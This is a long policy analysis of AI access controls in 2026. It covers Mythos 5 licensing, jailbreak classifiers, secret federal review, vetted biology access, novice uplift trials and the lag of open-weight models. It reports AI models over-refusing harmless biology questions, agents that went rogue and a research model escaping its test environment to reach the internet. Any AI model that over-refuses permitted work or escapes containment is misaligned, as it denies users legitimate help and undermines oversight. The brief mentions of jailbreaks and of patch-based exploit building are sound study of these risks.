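On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 had more safeguards than Mythos 5 but stayed under control for a few more days. This suggests that officials trusted a list of approved names more than they trusted classifiers.

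Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, almost 19 days after the shutdown. International Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working with the government on expanding access beyond a set of American organisations. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and address them, to work with officials on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the licence if circumstances change or if it thinks Anthropic has broken these promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the final letter contains no criteria for reimposing the licence and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

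Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block new techniques.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the administration, because Kessler named CAISI as the place where the department assesses such risks. If the safeguards that Amazon's researchers got past were already that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to come down within 90 minutes. But Anthropic relayed CAISI's judgement without any figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the new classifier improved on the old ones.

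### The price in blocked requests

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers then unlocks these requests but not the dangerous ones, and Anthropic says Amazon's technique was of this kind. The company had already made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic executive as expecting "some benign requests" to be blocked at first. Stamos's letter called the protections so aggressive that security people had joked about them on launch day.

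The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, but Anthropic does not appear to have published how much more often. As with refusals in the verification programmes, most diverted sessions are probably harmless, because honest users far outnumber attackers. Honest users whose sessions are diverted usually lose little, because they still get an answer from Opus 4.8. Biologists lose more, because Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model.

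So one report of a minor jailbreak left programmers around the world with a slightly worse tool. The classifier may still be worth having if it also stops more serious attacks, but the published evidence doesn't show whether it does.

Nobody had an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was, which made the June dispute harder to settle. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

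- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first of these. With a shared scale, the government could still have disagreed, but officials would have had to say which score they disputed.

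### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

OpenAI announced its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, the same day as Mythos 5's limited return. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The Stack cites Bloomberg as reporting that there were 20 partners, and The Next Web (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the government approved access customer by customer.

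OpenAI accepted government approval of its customers but objected to it in the same announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It wrote that the process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable procedure. OpenAI used the preview period to find out how often its safeguards interrupted legitimate work. In riskier cases, these safeguards can pause an answer partway through while a larger model reviews the conversation.

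General release followed on 9 July, as Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) reported, so the approved customers had Sol for 13 days before everyone else. That was a short head start for defenders, because maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw from Glasswing. The delay was less disruptive than Anthropic's shutdown, because nobody had yet built anything on Sol that could stop working. Collingridge would have predicted that, as happened here, a delay before people depend on a product does less damage than a recall afterwards. If governments intervene in releases at all, they should do it before launch.

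It is unclear whether Sol needed the delay. OpenAI reported that the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the parts needed for an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. On one test of exploit writing, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Mythos Preview had been public knowledge for only 80 days. The government does not appear to have published what it learned from the 13 days, so it is hard to say what the delay achieved.

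### The unpublished framework

The executive order set a deadline of 1 August for a permanent procedure, and the administration met it. Two days later, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then showed the framework to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were mostly not among them. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

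The arrangement was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether a developer that took part could still share a model with other governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute produced the best early outside evidence on Mythos Preview.

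Large developers gain from the secrecy. A company that has read the framework can plan its launch dates around the review, choose partners that officials are likely to accept and tell investors what to expect. A small company has to guess whether its next model counts as a covered frontier model. Most small companies probably don't build anything close to the threshold, but they can't be sure without knowing what it is. An open-weight developer has the most at stake, because it can't withdraw a model if officials object after release.

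The government also benefits, because it can change an unpublished procedure without explaining why. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's process, so the review is hard to describe as voluntary.

The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests classified. If it published the tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which abilities worry officials most. Publishing the steps of the procedure would not create these risks, so the White House could disclose who must be consulted, how long each stage may last and how a developer can appeal.

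The argument for letting regulators see models early is that they will learn something and make better rules. American officials probably learned a lot in the second half of 2026, but the public, most developers and foreign regulators could not see what those officials had learned or check whether it was right.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can loosen control in public, though with a far less dangerous product. On 5 October 2026, with the state's approval, an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) gives the stages of oversight, and the rule of three from the ChatGPT case shows roughly how much confidence each stage can support.

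| Patients | What the physician does | Highest error rate consistent with a perfect record so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | About 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every prescription afterwards | About 0.6% after 500 patients |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These numbers are small, but they suit the risk. If the system goes wrong for 3% of patients and the harm is a rash, a doctor can treat it. But 500 patients would be far too few to test a drug with a rare and fatal side effect. A good rule sets both a number of patients and a maximum number of mistakes, above which the next stage doesn't begin.

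Everyone involved in Utah can still tell when the next stage starts. Nolla Health knows what it has to do, a competitor can plan for the same path, and a critic can argue that 100 should have been 1,000. Only a small group can have that argument about the federal framework. A regulator can't schedule the release of a hacking model in quite the same way, because one successful misuse could do enormous damage and there is no equivalent of a physician approving each answer. But a regulator could publish comparable conditions, such as the number of hours of outside testing a model must undergo without a universal jailbreak, or the share of reported flaws that defenders must repair before the model goes on general sale.

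### The November pause and unreleased models

By late autumn Anthropic was restraining itself more than the government required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The release pause lasts until the filters are good enough, so its value depends on who judges them.

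One possible answer is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's, so they can examine a model long before customers see it. Anthropic committed to this earlier in the autumn and has started working with some evaluators. A White House accord advocated similar steps for the rest of the industry, and Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators alongside risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, which was also the weakness of OpenAI's arrangement with its research partners for GPT-2. A law guaranteeing evaluators' access would help.

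OpenAI has moved its own checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one review before a model passes from research to staff use and another before release. Employees are now the first group of users in the company's staged release.

The summer's escapes from test environments had been an argument for this. In July, OpenAI's agents went rogue and targeted Hugging Face (*OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, an OpenAI research model that no customer had used gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and now keeps frontier training off the live internet.

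Checking customers' passports and limiting access to trusted partners do nothing about accidents like these. The federal review can also come late, because a developer may hand over a model only 30 days before its partners get it, after the company's own staff have been running it for some time. Withholding a model from the public may even lengthen the time when only its developer is watching it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait during that period before it uses each new frontier model in its own research on making models more capable.

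## Vetted access in biology

AI developers restrict help with biology much as they restrict help with hacking, but biological harm is harder to remedy. A programmer can often patch a software flaw in days or weeks and send the fix to every affected machine. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months, and manufacturers then had to make billions of doses. Nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread, or undo the deaths it causes before vaccines are available.

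A head start is much less useful in biology than in cybersecurity. Project Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview to fix the same software flaws it might have helped an attacker exploit. Scientists with early access to a biology model can work on vaccines, tests and treatments, but they are unlikely to finish in a few weeks or even a year. Vetted access in biology therefore usually aims to keep a capability away from most people indefinitely.

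Vetting access is easier in biology because few people need the most dangerous knowledge. Hardly any biologists need advice on obtaining a pandemic pathogen, whereas security testers write working attacks all the time. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology questions into three sets to test which ones AI models refuse. Most of the researchers work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

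| Set | What it covers | Who should get answers | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | A few topics that could contribute to a pandemic | Almost nobody | 249 |
| Biomedical dual-use research | General techniques for working with viruses and other pathogens | Verified researchers | 149 |
| Related biology | Harmless topics, and well-known facts about risky ones | Everyone | 144 |

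Marshall and colleagues think only a tiny fraction of biology belongs in the first set. If they are right, a company could refuse nearly everyone's questions about that set without slowing much research. Vetted access matters most for the middle set, which many honest scientists need.

### Restricting data, answers and tools

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, did this with Evo 2, a model it trained on DNA sequences and released in 2025. It excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. Arc published the weights, so it could not vet users or block their requests, but the copies people downloaded had still not been trained on those viruses.

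Vaccine researchers also face this gap in the model's knowledge, and they can't fill it by proving who they are. Someone with suitable data can also train a downloaded model further, so the safeguard depends on who can get that data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses a proposal in the journal *Science* that would therefore control the data. The proposal sorts pathogen data into five levels with matching technical restrictions, and includes rules for data that laboratories have yet to produce.

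A company that hosts its model can block answers instead. Anthropic introduced stricter blocking in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. In the company's own trial, people planning how to acquire such a weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as people without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Sonnet 4, according to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Anthropic added classifiers that block dangerous biology questions, and exempted some vetted customers who needed answers for legitimate work.

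In 2025, OpenAI offered a less restricted version of GPT-5 to some vetted life-science customers. In April 2026 it announced a specialised model in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*. To get access, organisations had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit use to approved users in secure settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. At first, only business customers in the United States could apply. A separate programme, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use the company's general models for biology.

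In May OpenAI also began sponsoring access for vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools and offered federal agencies early access, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*. This programme resembles Project Glasswing more than the other biology programmes do, because OpenAI chooses participants for their work on defence.

Biological design tools are specialised AI models that can, for example, design proteins or predict how a virus might mutate. Zakaria (2026) warns in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that tools which speed up work on drugs and vaccines could also help someone develop a new pathogen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, proposed "managed access" in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Developers would rate each tool's risk and give the riskier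 ones only to users whose legitimacy they had checked. They could also oversee how people used those tools. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans a similar system for a research platform that scientists, health officials and vaccine makers around the world will share.

Vetted access came too late for many of the riskiest tools. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of advanced biological tools. They judged that 13 of the most capable tools, or 23%, had high potential for misuse. Eight of the 13 were already fully open. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds on this index. In a separate survey of 375 biological tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

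Steph Guerra, lead author on a later RAND plan, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that open tools and data, including those from universities, were more concerning than those of drug companies, which mostly keep theirs private. Guerra added that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

How much these restrictions achieve depends partly on how much AI would help someone who wanted to do harm. Researchers can estimate this with uplift trials that use harmless substitutes for dangerous work.

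*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of AI assistance for novices in biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models might help if those safeguards failed. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

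Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI was useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had.

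The more detailed results mostly favoured AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The top of that range is probably the most useful number for a regulator, because it suggests that mid-2025 models did not make novices like these several times more likely to succeed.

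### Why novices did better on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when people worked only on computers. The study gave biology problems to 57 novices, with up to 13 hours allowed for some problems. Ten of the novices came from fields such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had a technical background and could program. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts working without it.

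The comparison of studies that includes Anthropic's planning trial also lists two small laboratory trials from 2025.

| Trial | People | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence that AI helped |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | AI group did better, but too few people to be sure |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
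| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer | Accuracy above 17% with AI, about 5% without |

The simplest explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill, while a correct answer is often enough for work on a computer. People in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. The two studies also measured success differently. Participants in the computer study got credit for each correct answer, while those in the laboratory trial had to complete three difficult tasks to count as a success.

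Lack of practical skill can't explain the whole difference, though. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's chat logs and notebooks for a task that began with choices people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the first of these choices correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had entered the laboratory with a workable plan. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

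The models had often given wrong advice. People with a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work, so correct advice wouldn't necessarily have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. But failures caused by bad advice are much less reassuring than failures caused by poor laboratory skills, because developers can improve the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

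Participants' skill at using the models limited the results in both studies. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. In the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, as also happened in the British study of medical advice. A determined attacker might spend longer learning to use the models than these volunteers did.

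Both trials tested models from 2025. Claude Opus 4 came out partway through the computer study, so only 11% of participants used it. That makes the study a poor test of the safeguards Anthropic introduced with that model, although 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Developers now also test models that do more of the work themselves. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out without a person. If real laboratories become automated enough, a trial of how well novices do laboratory work by hand could miss most of the danger.

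### Learning without a public release

Like the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview, these trials show that regulators can learn about a danger without relying on public use. In this case, public use could have revealed the danger clearly only through an outbreak. The researchers could also remove the safety classifiers and compare people with and without AI, which regulators can't easily do with a product on sale.

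Before seeing the laboratory trial's results, a group of experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. After they saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk became much more similar, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that if a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This rough guess gives regulators some idea of what a trial result would mean for public safety. No regulator appears to have changed a rule because of either trial.

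The main weakness of these trials is that they are slow. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to an account by one of the people who ran it, published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. AI companies launched four leading models while the trial was running. It ended in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and the analysis of the models' wrong advice followed in November. That analysis gave regulators a good explanation of how the models had failed, but by then the models were more than a year old.

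The cost is small for a large AI company, and according to METR's proposal, a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle. The proposal is to run a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model released in between. This plan would work only if a developer could strengthen its safeguards after a bad result, so it would not suit a model whose weights were already public. The quicker tests also need to predict what people can do in a laboratory. A $3.4 million grant announced in UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) will pay for research on that.

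A trial can also measure marginal risk directly, by comparing a new model with one already available. The AI developer Reflection did this on a small scale before releasing its model Beam. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. Reflection acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant. The comparison was sensible, but a trial too small to detect a difference can't show that a release is safe.

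Regulators can save time by deciding in advance how they will respond to a trial's results. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) proposes an "if-then" approach that links each dangerous capability to a policy response. Officials could then debate the response while a trial was still running. They would also need trials with experts, because an expert who gets help with a new pathogen could do more damage than a novice who follows known steps. According to a METR publication, such trials will be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

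### Scientists who are refused or delayed

Many researchers complain that AI models refuse ordinary biology questions. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models about a soap-like substance that helps remove human DNA from patients' samples so that microbial DNA is easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Anthropic's older Opus 5 answered well, as did several open-weight models, one of which tied for the best answer and cost five cents. They also complain that Claude's refusals are erratic, because in one week it refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis but freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses.

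Their experiment used a single question, but SecureBio has measured refusals more systematically with the BioTIER questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the 144 questions that everyone should be able to ask, wrongly refusing about 90. A week later it answered 56.7% and wrongly refused about 62. An ordinary biologist would probably meet fewer refusals, because the test deliberately includes harmless questions that sound similar to dangerous ones.

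Over the same week, Opus 5.5 continued to refuse about 99% of the questions in the two riskier sets. Anthropic thus got the model to answer about 28 more harmless questions with almost no change in its refusals of risky ones, so many of the earlier refusals were probably unnecessary. The company says it has continued to reduce mistaken blocks. METR's author argues that developers should introduce safeguards before they urgently need them, partly because customers' complaints help fix such mistakes. This is reasonable, but scientists have to put up with a worse product while the developer learns.

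Grok 4.7, from xAI, showed the opposite pattern. In early November it answered at least 97% of the harmless questions but refused only about 80% of the 398 risky ones, leaving about 80 that it did not refuse. The inconvenience of Opus 5.5 seems minor if one of those answers could contribute to an epidemic, but many of the risky questions belong to the middle set, which verified researchers are supposed to be able to ask. A virologist without an exemption would find Opus 5.5 almost useless for that work.

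Access programmes help only the scientists who can join them. OpenAI's biology programmes admit organisations, so an independent researcher cannot apply alone. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in the United States and opened it worldwide 148 days later. It is hard to say how much research this delayed, because laboratories elsewhere could still use other models. Delays to medical research can lead to deaths, though the people an earlier discovery would have helped are hard to count. That is a good reason to make vetting for the middle set quick and open to individuals.

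Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that developers should rely more on checking users and less on filtering content. They point out that nobody can reliably predict what a newly designed biological sequence will do, so a filter may miss a dangerous one that doesn't resemble any known threat. They propose three tiers of user checks, similar to those banks use against money laundering.

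But checking users' professions would probably not have stopped the people who worried Anthropic in 2026. In September the company described five cases in which people evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, some of it on bird flu. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that these users were working scientists and that Anthropic could not tell whether they intended harm. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts.

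A developer therefore needs to know what a project is for and who oversees it, as OpenAI's conditions for GPT-Rosalind require. A university's biosafety committee is usually better placed to judge this than an AI company, since it can question the researchers and inspect the laboratory. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that no law required Anthropic to block these users. Another company could have allowed the same work to continue.

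## Open-weight models and how long restricted access lasts

A hacker or biologist refused by one company can apply to another, or download an open-weight model without being vetted. Restricting access therefore keeps a capability scarce only until someone releases an open-weight model with similar capability. In 2026 this took roughly two to seven months, depending on the capability and how the delay was measured.

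### What developers give up by publishing weights

Publishing weights is the widest kind of release because the developer can no longer withdraw the model, see how people use it or close anyone's account. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

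Safeguards don't last either, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to comply with the harmful requests its developer trained it to refuse. Often they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported.

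Honest users benefit from the same lack of control. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so its patients' records never reach the developer. Researchers can retrain the model and study its inner workings without asking permission. Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, so a firm that had built its product on them would have kept operating when Anthropic shut down Fable 5 for almost 19 days in June.

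Open weights also reach people whom vetting leaves out, such as a security researcher in a country where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak. Open-weight models can be good enough for serious defensive work. The software company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

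The largest open models are expensive to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Solaiman and colleagues price an Nvidia H200 processor with 141 gigabytes of memory at about $32,000, and estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights occupy. At one byte per parameter, K3 would need 24 of these processors, which would cost about $770,000, excluding servers.

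Few criminals will spend that much, but they can rent the model by the hour. The company renting it out could watch for misuse, much as a closed developer does. People can run smaller models at home, without this check. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

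### The marginal risk test

In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test for such releases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Studies of misuse had often shown that an open model could help with something harmful, without asking whether people could already do it just as easily. The test has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
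2. Estimate the existing risk, for example from search engines and closed models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or software updates.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The researchers applied these steps to earlier studies and concluded that there was too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models. That conclusion was fair, but it didn't show that the risk was small.

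The idea of marginal risk soon influenced policy. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, considered it and advised the government to monitor open weights for now rather than restrict them.

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained one of them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with its closed model o3 and with other open models. The retrained model did worse than o3 and was not substantially more capable than the open models people could already download. OpenAI was right to test what an attacker could make from the weights, because an attacker has no reason to use the published version unchanged.

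The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on which models are already available. On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo, four weeks after Moonshot had published a stronger one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo's marginal risk is probably close to zero, at least on general ability, but only because Moonshot went first. As with the different sizes of GPT-2, every release in a series could pass a marginal-risk test even if the releases together add a lot of risk.

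### How far open models lag behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between closed and open models with an index of general ability that combines many tests. For each open model, Raschka counted the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier.

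By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. For 64 days only closed models had K3.1 Pro's level of ability, and no open model had yet matched anything slightly better. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

In cybersecurity the lag was longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Lee and Barry, uses an Epoch AI index built from security tests. In October the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with a score of 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

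The lag of six to seven months is measured to the date of the comparison in October, but people could download GLM-5.3 before then. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced in mid-August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Raschka measures to the day of release. By that method, counting to the end of August, the lag was between four and five months.

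AISI's own tests give a similar range. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the simulated company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. A long attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5.

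Some of these comparisons may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 8 December 2026) is the most direct measurement of the head start that restricted access gives. AISI compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones, but neither model completed the hardest. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted organisations on 9 June, and anyone could download K3.1 Pro 148 days later. For about two weeks of that period, the Commerce Department's order blocked all access to Mythos 5.

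### Subtracting the time it takes to repair software

A lag of 148 days doesn't give defenders 148 days of safety. They have to find a flaw, verify it, write a patch and get people to install it. With every time in days, the head start left over is

*H* = *L* − (*F* + *V* + *P* + *I*)

where *L* is the lag between vetted defenders and attackers, *F* is the time to find the flaw, *V* to verify it, *P* to patch it and *I* to install the patch. When *H* is negative, attackers get the capability while people are still running the flawed program.

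Some of these times come from Project Glasswing's figures. Patching one serious flaw took two weeks, and at that rate a team with four flaws would need eight weeks. At the pace of reviews in May, the last flaw in Anthropic's backlog of 4,450 would have waited 127 days to be checked, and the average flaw about 64. Installation times range from days to months, so the ones below are only illustrative.

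| | Browser with automatic updates | Average open-source project | Overloaded project with slow users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and verify | 7 | 64 | 127 |
| Patch | 14 | 14 | 56 |
| Install | 7 | 30 | 90 |
| Total days | 28 | 108 | 273 |
| Head start with a 93-day lag | 65 | −15 | −180 |
| Head start with a 148-day lag | 120 | 40 | −125 |
| Head start with a 195-day lag | 167 | 87 | −78 |

The 93-day lag is Raschka's figure for general ability, and the 195-day lag is the middle of Lee and Barry's range for cybersecurity. The browser is safe at every lag, and the overloaded project isn't safe at any of them. Whether the average project is safe depends on the lag, and the longer lags are more relevant to hacking.

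A negative number doesn't mean that an attack will happen, since an attacker would still have to look at that program and find the same flaw. Slow users could gain 60 days by installing patches in 30 days instead of 90, almost as much as the whole 64-day lag at K3.1 Pro's release. A developer would find it very hard to gain two months by vetting its customers more carefully.

The formula also doesn't account for attackers learning about a flaw from its published fix instead of finding it themselves. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) supplied GLM-5.3 with Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Working offline and without human help, the model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Bogaart,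 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the researchers could not do the same with Chrome.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has already built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after fixing them, to protect people who update slowly. This protects them less if a model can build an attack from the fix itself.

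For a flaw with a published patch, the lag between open and closed models no longer matters. Users are exposed for the time it takes to install the patch, minus the time it takes to build an attack. If an attack takes two days to build and the patch takes 30 days to install, users are exposed for 28 days. A patch published in April, when few people had a model that could use it to build an attack, was therefore safer than the same patch published in November. Defenders should use a head start early and ship each patch as soon as they publish it.

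### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to make it less useful to attackers. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But K3.1 Pro still scored 48 points higher than K3, about five-sixths of the 57.5-point gain it would have made without the removal. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a single attempt with the stronger version. The model may, however, fail the same tasks every time, in which case repetition would help less.

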